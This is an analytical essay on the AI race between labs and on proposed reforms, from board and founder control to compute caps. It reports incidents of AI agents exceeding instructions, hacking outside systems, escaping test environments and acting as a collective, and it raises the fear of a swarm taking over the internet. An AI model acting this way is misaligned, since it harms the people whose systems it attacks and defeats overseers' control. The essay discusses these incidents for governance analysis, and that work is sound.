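By early September, Altman had told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing its work, possibly alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Hassabis had taken a similar position in January. Days before Altman's meeting, researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing.

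Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next models. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which he thought the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that a swarm like that could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wrote that every lab should act as if the incident had been its own.

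His plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only one on its own. It would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, to let them check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. The other two steps, which would limit the rate of progress, required coordination among companies in democratic countries and then agreement with authoritarian governments.

This division fits the structural explanation well, since the step that would slow Anthropic down is the one that depends on other labs doing the same. It also fits distrust, because someone who fears careless rivals would want inspectors inside every lab, and Amodei did call on governments to require the same access elsewhere. But by starting with his own company, he made Anthropic easier for rivals to trust and learned nothing about them. That kind of trust can help end a race in Fudenberg and Koh's models,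 but the offer doesn't show that Anthropic would slow down.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, replied that the labs were free to slow down immediately. That is a good answer to any leader who claims to have no choice at all, because no law stopped Anthropic from training its models more slowly, and within three months it did delay one.

It is a weaker answer to Amodei's argument. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. The labs also weren't entirely free to slow down together. Amodei says some helpful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sacks was advising the government that could have provided that support, so his explanation of the race suited him as much as the labs' suited them.

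In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. The company's conduct that month was mixed. In the week before 28 September, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. On the 28th it also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar": it had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

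The next day, at its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life. While Altman was speaking, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) describes both events in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

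If the Times is right, the accidents slowed OpenAI down after the warnings had failed to. Overconfidence could explain this, but the company's incentives had also changed. After the break-ins, continuing as before risked new laws and angry customers, so even a leader who had always believed the warnings would have had more to lose by continuing than by stopping.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It was the closest the labs came to a common rule all year. Basu reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

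Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone may train a model, and it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start".

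The Accord contained no common rule, so it couldn't test whether labs slow down under one. It could have tested the prediction about distrust if it had quickly put independent evaluators inside every lab and their findings had reassured the other labs, but two months isn't long enough to expect that. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the Accord encouraged similar steps across the industry, but a lab's agreement to be inspected doesn't itself give rivals findings that would reassure them.

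Six competitors signed the same page on the same day, which shows that their quarrels needn't prevent an agreement that requires little of them. Musk's company and Altman's both signed, five months after the two men had faced each other in court. If personal hatred were the main obstacle to a slowdown, it might have prevented this agreement too, though a request from the president is hard for any of them to refuse.

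OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October, after tightening security and cutting that training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, had told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

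### Anthropic's six weeks

Both companies made new proposals on 30 November. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a five-part law that included limits on speed to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He also disclosed the delay mentioned earlier, which pushed back the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Its start moved from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

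Anthropic's six-week delay is the year's hardest event to explain by ego or incentives alone. No rule shared by the labs required it, and nobody had confirmed that Anthropic's rivals were being careful. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses. He also said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. If the leading American labs are three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of that gap.

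The sacrifice could be smaller than it looks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages of training anyway. In that case the pause would be part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose him if it were false. That's a reasonable argument against outright lying, but a real delay could still require little sacrifice.

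A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, noted that OpenAI had already lost about as much time that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks and keep roughly the same position relative to its closest rival. This would fit the structural explanation well, because the pressure to hurry falls when a competitor slows down, and it would also fit distrust. But Anthropic didn't pause in August, when OpenAI's training had stopped, which counts against both explanations. RogerDearnaley also credits Anthropic with other sacrifices, such as moving many researchers from capability research to safety.

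Lotz reports that Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit. If the company trained four such models a year, the waits would add up to eight weeks, but progress would slow by less than that because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. The wait matters more as a precedent, because it restrains the use of AI to build AI, the part of the race that Amodei says worries him most, and because Anthropic adopted it before any law required it.

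OpenAI's proposal on the same day was bolder but less specific. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to prove they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules cautious labs would fall behind, and said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

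The proposal's lack of numbers doesn't show whether the two men are sincere. A leader who wanted credit without sacrifice would be very comfortable with such a proposal, but so would a sincere leader who thought no company should choose the numbers alone, and the two men do say that society must decide how far superintelligence should go. If governments proposed a specific first limit that OpenAI's next model would exceed, the company's response would be much better evidence.

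### What Google, Meta and xAI did

Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, and senior staff at Google and Meta signed the July statement. None of the three companies seems to have announced a delay comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, though they had some reason to consider one. Meta, for instance, had reported that its models escaped from a restricted test environment, as Anthropic's models had.

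The different behavior of companies in the same race looks like evidence for the personal explanation. Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes to order a six-week delay without other shareholders' support, so if they didn't order one, they presumably didn't want to. Amodei wanted to delay, or was willing to. From this comparison, a lab's leader seems to affect what precautions it takes.

But the companies' circumstances also differ. OpenAI had caused the most notorious accident, and Anthropic's models were responsible for most of the accidents the UK institute recorded. The two companies also had many of the strongest models. A lab near the front can stay there after losing six weeks, but a lab that is trying to catch up would fall further behind. Meta's silence may therefore reflect its position as much as Zuckerberg's character. Still, these differences can't fully explain Google's case,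 since it had strong models and plenty of money.

### Four readings of the year

Cowen suggested ignoring the speeches and watching spending on computing. By that measure, nobody had slowed down. On 29 September, the day after it held back Astra, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", so he apparently thought public shareholders might interfere with those decisions. But he was still raising money to expand. Anthropic also raised money, in its case on the stock market, in November, the month its delay began.

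These facts are evidence against the idea that the leaders had decided to leave the race. They are weaker evidence about whether the leaders wanted to slow down, because labs order computing years ahead and a six-week delay needn't change those orders. Liu reports that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors. A lab that monitored everything it ran would use about a sixth of its computing for monitoring, and would need to buy more machines to do the same amount of other work. Its total spending can therefore rise while it becomes more careful. The share of its computing that a lab uses for capability research would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see that.

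Cory Doctorow, a writer and longtime critic of technology monopolies, thinks the firms want relief from competition. Amodei helps Doctorow's case in his September essay by promising labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A common rule would also let the companies spend less on beating one another. Competition law is normally meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back.

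Other facts fit Doctorow's reading less well. Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than any federal one, and that he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits just because they have followed the rules. A firm trying to protect itself from competition would usually want the opposite. Six weeks without training the next model also gives competitors an opening. But Anthropic's willingness to admit inspectors doesn't refute Doctorow, because members of a cartel also need a way to check that nobody is cheating. People who want safety and people who want a market with little competition would ask for much the same oversight, and they would differ mainly in whether they wanted the rules to bind the companies even when inconvenient.

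Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, sees self-deception at the labs. If he's right, a lab should repeatedly judge its own safety in ways that let it carry on. OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed warnings, which fits this pattern, as does Anthropic's conclusion in August, from its own report, that it didn't need to pause. Anthropic's decision in November doesn't fit, because the company found that its security and alignment fell short of what the next models required, and it lost time as a result. It might have learned something in those three months, or it might have judged itself too generously in August. An outside evaluation from August would help to settle which, but Anthropic's evaluators began work only after Amodei's September essay.

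The mathematician Olle Häggström and the forecaster Eli Lifland think the labs have done too little. Amodei's own standard supports their view. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. The six-week delay is about a ninth of one year and applies to one company. The best common rule in Gan's model also adds several years.

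Whether the labs did enough is a separate question from why they acted. A leader who wanted a year's delay, but believed six weeks was the longest possible without losing to a worse rival, would have acted as Amodei did. A leader who thought six weeks was the shortest delay that would look serious might have done the same.

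## Reforms aimed at people

The best way to fix a problem isn't always to act on its cause. Careless drivers are a personal cause of train accidents, but railways also use a structural remedy, fitting brakes that stop any train that passes a red signal. The reverse happens with conflicts of interest in court. Almost any judge would be tempted to favor a company owned by a brother, so the cause is structural, but the usual remedy is to give the case to a different judge.

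A speed limit for every lab might be the best answer to a race that vanity started, and leaders who better resist incentives could help even if incentives drive the race. The main proposals aimed at people would replace leaders, test executives and make them personally liable, limit founders' votes, or protect employees who object.

### Five days at OpenAI

A board that thinks its chief executive is reckless can appoint someone more careful. OpenAI's board was unusually well placed to do this in November 2023, because the nonprofit's directors controlled the company and had no duty to maximise investors' profits. Four of the six voted to dismiss Altman: Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

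On Friday 17 November the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

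Investors and senior staff spent Saturday pressing the directors to take Altman back. He came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the directors replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

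Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. In return, D'Angelo stayed, Altman and Brockman didn't immediately get their seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

The staff had several reasons to revolt. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors never gave them a proper explanation. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave credible, since they could keep working together at a company that had plenty of computing power and already held rights to much of OpenAI's technology. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but insisting on it might have left them governing a nearly empty company.

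Directors with no financial stake lost to employees with shares and a partner with billions invested, but the shares don't fully explain why the staff wanted Altman in particular. Another chief executive could have promised to go ahead with the sale, and a less popular one might have left without resistance. Loyalty, money and Microsoft's offer all gave the staff reasons to back Altman, so it's unclear from this episode how much each mattered.

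Altman's brief removal also doesn't show whether a different leader would have slowed OpenAI down. Emmett Shear, who served as interim CEO, had written two months earlier that if AI was moving at a speed of 10, it should aim for 1 or 2. But he held the job for about two days, which he spent on the crisis, so his views on pace were never tested. He also said that the board hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not a concern about safety or the pace of development. Trust and safety may not have been entirely separate issues, however, because Sutskever and Murati had complained about Altman's handling of safety as well as his honesty.

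A leader removed by a company's board can still join the race elsewhere, so the removal may add a competitor. Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI in 2024 and started AI companies, as Musk and Amodei had done before them. If Altman's dismissal had lasted, he would have been running a lab inside Microsoft within days, probably with many of the same researchers.

### What Britain requires of its bankers

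Britain's financial regulators can bar someone from the whole industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", it wrote. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, starting with banks in March 2016 and later extending to insurers and most other financial firms. It is probably the best-studied precedent for holding executives personally accountable for a risky business.

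Two regulators run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises their conduct. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how it works. A bank must get approval before appointing a chief executive, head of finance, chair of the board or another of its most senior decision-makers. The candidate must be honest, competent and financially sound. Each senior manager then has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control, and the regulators can act against any who don't. New employers must also obtain references covering the previous six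 years, which makes it harder for a banker with a bad record to start afresh elsewhere. Below this level, firms themselves certify each year that staff in risky jobs are fit to do them.

Unlike approval, which affects who gets the job, liability changes the incentives of whoever has it. Liability could therefore be useful even if the structural explanation of the AI race is entirely right.

In the PRA's survey, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The PRA itself advised caution about these figures because it was questioning firms it regulates, and Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than a tenth of those firms. A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong.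 The share who agreed rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. This is more believable evidence of a modest improvement, although the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone. But firms probably withdrew some applications because they expected the PRA to refuse them, and they may not put forward people who would fail, so the test could be stricter than it looks.

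Punishment has been rarer still. According to IFA Magazine's *Just one senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*, the FCA had opened 64 investigations and taken one enforcement action, although more than half of the investigations were still open. In an earlier reply, when the count was 34, the FCA pointed out that about 48,000 of the firms had joined only in December 2019. According to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*, the one person punished was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. The two regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising someone he had hired, and he kept his job for another three years.

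The PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808. In early 2024, JD Supra counted this as only the third successful case by either regulator under the regime's conduct rules. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) obtained figures showing that since 2022 the FCA had taken action against senior managers in two cases and closed 28 without action.

Few cases could mean that the threat works, or that bankers have little to fear. On HSF Kramer's figures, a manager whose case the FCA closed had about a one in fifteen chance of a penalty. If the penalty were the Wyelands fine, the expected cost would be

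$$\tfrac{1}{15}\times £118{,}808 \approx £7{,}900$$

A well-paid banker could easily absorb that penalty, and the founder of an AI lab with billions of dollars in shares wouldn't notice it. But the Wyelands chief executive also agreed never again to take a role in regulated finance. A similar restriction would matter more than a financial penalty to people who care more about building AGI than about money.

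The British government now thinks parts of the regime are not worth the burden they put on firms, which it wants to halve. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove the yearly certificates from statute and to let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the regulators made that proposal in October 2026, and that the FCA expects it to save firms £229.9 million a year. The FCA conceded that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360 UK's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers are worried about the switch to notification. None of these plans would abolish senior managers' personal responsibility, so that part of the regime has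 the best claim to have survived ten years of use.

### A version for AI labs

The statement of responsibilities would be the easiest part to copy. Every lab would have to name the person responsible for training a model, securing it and releasing it. At Anthropic, this would make it clear before an emergency who decides whether to release a dangerous model. If OpenAI's executives did dismiss warnings before the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator could have asked the responsible executive what steps they took.

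The Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI in British retail finance, partly supports this reasoning. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the review holds that personal accountability discourages firms from pursuing growth regardless of the consequences and from treating penalties as one more expense. But the review also predicts that as AI systems act more independently, managers will find it harder to show that anyone had meaningful control. That problem would be worse at a frontier lab, where even a careful executive may not know what a new model will do.

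Liability has a more basic limit because it works only if someone is left to enforce it. Courts can still punish a bank's former managers after it collapses, but neither the courts nor the managers would survive the worst outcomes that AI leaders describe. Regulators would therefore have to punish smaller failures earlier, such as skipping a required test, and the British record suggests they would seldom do so.

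Copying the approval test is harder. It could be valuable, because in some models of the race the least careful lab sets the standard for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five labs and that 30 percent of the people who might lead one are reckless. Without a test, the chance that at least one lab has a reckless leader is 83 percent. Suppose next that a test catches 80 percent of reckless candidates and passes all the others. The share of approved leaders who are reckless is then

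$$\frac{0.3\times 0.2}{0.3\times 0.2+0.7}\approx 8\%$$

and the chance that at least one of the five is reckless falls to about 34 percent. A test that catches only half of them leaves it at 62 percent.

No existing test reliably screens out founders driven by ego. The British test looks for dishonesty and incompetence, so a brilliant, solvent founder who can't bear to lose would probably pass it. Researchers who study executives still disagree about how to measure narcissism. A regulator would also have to bar some founders from running companies they built, and it could do that only in its own country.

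### Limits on founders' votes

Since boards can't dismiss founders who hold most of the votes, some reformers want to limit those votes. Stock exchanges or lawmakers could require one vote per share, or make a founder's extra votes expire after a set number of years. Most of Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly backed equal voting rights at annual meetings, but Zuckerberg's own votes have defeated the proposal every time.

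Giving investors more votes could speed up the race, because they may want companies to move faster. Anthropic could delay its next model by six weeks without asking its new shareholders, which might have been harder for a company under ordinary shareholder control. The effect could also go the other way, since Meta's investors have sometimes asked for less spending on new technology. But they were asking for better returns, and would presumably welcome a faster race if it were profitable.

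Reformers could instead give the votes to a body with no financial stake, as OpenAI and Anthropic have partly done. This can achieve little alone, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman in 2023 and he returned within days. Altman had no controlling votes and, by his own account, no direct stake in the company. His power came from the employees who were prepared to leave with him. Limiting votes would make it possible to dismiss Musk or Zuckerberg, which it currently isn't, but it wouldn't guarantee that the dismissal lasted.

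### Employees who object

Employees often know about a danger long before regulators or directors do, so protecting those who speak up could make a leader's recklessness harder to hide. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. A California law passed in 2025 forbids frontier labs from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who could deal with it.

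In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which tested how much freedom such researchers have. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed early reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied.

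ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives two accounts of why the researchers were dismissed. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but didn't say what the three had shared. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

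Both sides could be partly right. Any lab has good reason to guard its secrets, perhaps especially a careful one, because a leak could help someone steal or misuse a model. But a company can enforce a genuine policy most strictly against people whose disclosures are inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without seeing the messages.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, outside evaluators will also learn less, because they rely on staff to tell them where to look. California's law wouldn't obviously help, since it doesn't list evaluators such as METR among those employees can safely report to.

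In 2023 OpenAI's employees overturned the board's decision to remove the chief executive in five days. They succeeded because nearly all of them acted together, most had shares in the outcome, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Three safety researchers have no comparable power, and a lab can keep training models without them. Employees can restrain a company, but their most effective use of that power so far was to bring back a leader, not to slow the company down. Protection against dismissal would help individuals pass on information, but it wouldn't give them a say in what the company does with it.

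### How much a change of leader could achieve

The case for reforming people is stronger in AI than in most industries because so few people make the decisions. One reckless owner among a thousand bakeries harms few people, but a handful of people decide how fast the leading AI labs go, some of them can't be outvoted, and a single bad decision could affect everybody. Amodei's six-week delay suggests that their choices can differ, and in Polborn's model, replacing the more ambitious of two leaders makes both labs more careful. Lab leaders also influence the rules that will bind them, so a chief executive who stopped lobbying against outside audits could change the situation of every other lab.

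A new leader, however, would inherit the old one's problems. Altman's successor at OpenAI would take on its computing contracts, employees who hope to sell their shares, and a competitor, Anthropic, that is about as strong. Investors and directors would probably choose someone willing to handle these pressures by growing the company. When chief executives of ordinary companies die or leave for other reasons unrelated to strategy, company policy changes no more than usual.

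Each side of this argument is right under different conditions. In the model from the museum donation jar, with eager and reluctant founders as before, the difference between them depends on how hard the situation pushes:

| Pressure to race | Eager founder races | Reluctant founder races | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ($s=4$) | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| Moderate ($s=2$) | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
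| None ($s=0$) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |

In the formula, swapping founders achieves more than five times as much when the heavy pressure is halved. The formula may understate how much character matters under pressure, since overconfident executives stood out most in competitive industries. But if it is even roughly right, choosing better leaders will work best after something else has made the race less intense.

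## Reforms aimed at incentives

Governments, or the labs themselves, could make the race less intense by shrinking the prize, reducing the number of rivals, making each lab pay for more of the harm it might cause, or limiting how fast anyone may develop AI. A smaller prize slows leaders only if they wanted the part they lose, while a speed limit works whatever their motives, provided somebody can enforce it.

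### Sharing the profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large part of their profits, but only if those profits exceed a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. The paper argues that US corporate law permits such a commitment.

"The Windfall Clause" is mainly about fairness, not the speed of the race. In a talk about the project, O'Keefe said the goal was to distribute the gains from AI as well as possible, and traced that goal to Bostrom's principle that advanced AI should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. But in the simplest contest model, labs' effort is proportional to the prize, so reducing the prize should also slow them down.

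A windfall clause would probably do little about the present race for customers. If the threshold were 1 percent of world output, a company would owe nothing until its profits reached roughly $1.2 trillion a year. Anthropic's total revenue is about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. The clause would matter more to a leader racing for the much larger fortune that AGI might bring.

A lab that signed alone would also put itself at a disadvantage. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 and one promises to give away half of it if it wins. In the simplest model of such a contest, that lab cuts its spending from 25 to 11 while its rival cuts its own only to 22, so the first lab's chance of winning falls from a half to a third. Labs therefore have more reason to sign together than alone. They would also have to keep the promise once they had the money to give away. A similar promise,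 OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, lasted only from 2019 to 2025.

Taxes could reduce the reward for building AI first even if no lab agreed to them, but a badly designed tax could backfire. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions token taxes, which charge for the text that AI models process. If such a tax applied only to customers' use, serving customers would become less profitable, and a lab might move some of its computing to capability research.

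### Where motive matters

Suppose two labs compete for a profit of 100 and for status that each leader values at another 100. Halving the profit cuts each lab's spending by a quarter, from 50 to 37.5. If the leaders cared only about profit, spending would fall by half.

Now suppose that a law leaves the profit unchanged but caps each lab's spending at 20. Both labs would like to spend more, so both spend exactly 20, whatever their leaders' motives. The last column of the table shows how much one lab would gain, on average, by secretly exceeding the cap while its rival obeyed it.

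| What each lab competes for | No reform | Profit halved | Limit of 20 | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 20 | 0.6 |
| Profit of 100 and status worth 100 | 50 | 37.5 | 20 | 13.5 |

Motive affects how hard a limit is to enforce, but not how fast the labs go under a limit that works. The expected penalty for cheating would have to be about 24 times as high for the second pair of labs. A purely commercial prize of 200 would create the same temptation, but a regulator can at least estimate a company's profits, while it has no way to look up how much the founder wants a place in history.

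### Fewer rivals

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping another project if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

If labs believed such promises, they would have less to fear from a careful rival. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and a leader who trusts only his own lab will never decide that one is. The promise is also better suited to a race with a clear leader, and the top American labs are now rarely more than a few months apart. The promise might even encourage a rival to hurry, since the first lab to meet its conditions would get OpenAI's help.

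Mergers would reduce the number of rivals more directly. In the simplest contest model with a prize of 100, going from five labs to four reduces total spending only from 80 to 75, while going from three to two reduces it from 67 to 50. The reduction is the same whether the prize is money or status. But a merger usually requires at least one leader to give up being in charge, which someone who wants status or control will resist. Musk's plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla failed in 2018 partly for that reason. During the five days in 2023 when Altman was not CEO, OpenAI's board approached Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, and Amodei declined.

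Lower spending doesn't always reduce the danger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, mergers are beneficial under some conditions, but in Polborn's model the risk is highest with exactly two players. If Polborn is right, merging five labs into two would be riskier than keeping them separate, though merging all five into one would end the race among them.

A government could create that single lab by taking over the existing ones or by making them work on a public project. This would remove private profit as a reason to hurry, but officials may want to beat other countries as badly as founders want to beat one another. It would also concentrate power. Sutskever and Brockman warned in 2017 that one man might gain absolute control over AGI, and a single public project would give whoever ran the government the same opportunity. A public lab that merely joined the race would avoid this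 danger, but it would make the other labs hurry, and it would have to be careful enough to make up for that.

### Making labs pay for the harm

Liability law usually makes a company pay after it has caused harm, which works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion takes a shortcut that adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe costing the world $10 trillion. The shortcut adds $100 billion in expected harm. But a court could not recover more than the lab is worth, so the lab's own expected loss is only $1 billion.

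Compulsory insurance would make AI labs pay for some of the risk they create every year, even if nothing went wrong. Insurers would charge careless labs more because they would expect to pay for more accidents. The United States requires nuclear power companies to buy private insurance and to share the cost if damage from an accident at any one plant exceeds that coverage. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how well the others run their reactors. A similar pool for AI labs would make each lab bear part of the cost of the risks that labs impose on everyone else.

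Insurers would struggle to set the price because they normally rely on records of past accidents, and none exist for an AI catastrophe. They might also be unable to pay, as Anthropic has warned. Even the nuclear scheme leaves the worst case partly uncovered because Congress limits what the industry must pay.

A government can fine a company for breaking safety rules before a disaster happens. In June, Anthropic proposed civil penalties tied to a company's global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, Quartz (2026) reported. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate, a fine of 1 percent of annual revenue would be about $670 million, roughly half of what it reportedly pays SpaceX each month for computing. So one such fine might not deter a company that thought AGI was close.

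### A limit on research computing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November 2026 by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, proposes limiting speed directly by capping the share of its computing power that a lab can use for capability research. The lab could still use its other machines to serve customers or study safety, so it would lose less than it would by leaving them idle.

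Every lab would log the jobs that ran on its chips, including who started them and how many hours they took. People and AI systems would then sort these jobs into capability research and other uses. Anything that makes models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also helped safety. The lab would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

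Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a lab that uses 64 percent of its computing for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. This split seems fairly realistic. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

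Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use it to set up a more lasting policy, such as an international agreement. They say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. The best common rule in Gan's model is much stricter than their cap, allowing only 0.06 percent.

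There is some independent reason to think that a cap would slow progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. If labour stayed the same, cutting research computing from 64 to 15 percent would multiply the speed of progress by

$$\left(\frac{15}{64}\right)^{0.45}\approx 0.52$$

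But AI now does much of the labour, and AI working on research would also count towards the cap. If labour fell by the same proportion as computing, progress would slow to 23 percent of its former speed. The true effect would probably be somewhere in between.

Under a percentage cap, a lab can still increase its research computing by buying more machines. In this example, it would need a little over four times as many machines to return to its original amount of research computing. That would take time and a great deal of money, but Anthropic already has huge amounts of computing on order. A lasting rule might therefore need to limit the total amount of research computing as well as its share.

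Labs could delay training new models, as Anthropic did for six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that researchers would keep improving their methods during a delay, so progress could jump when training resumed. He argues that nearly every way of pacing AI needs audited disclosures, since a lab could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored computers.

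### How a lab could cheat

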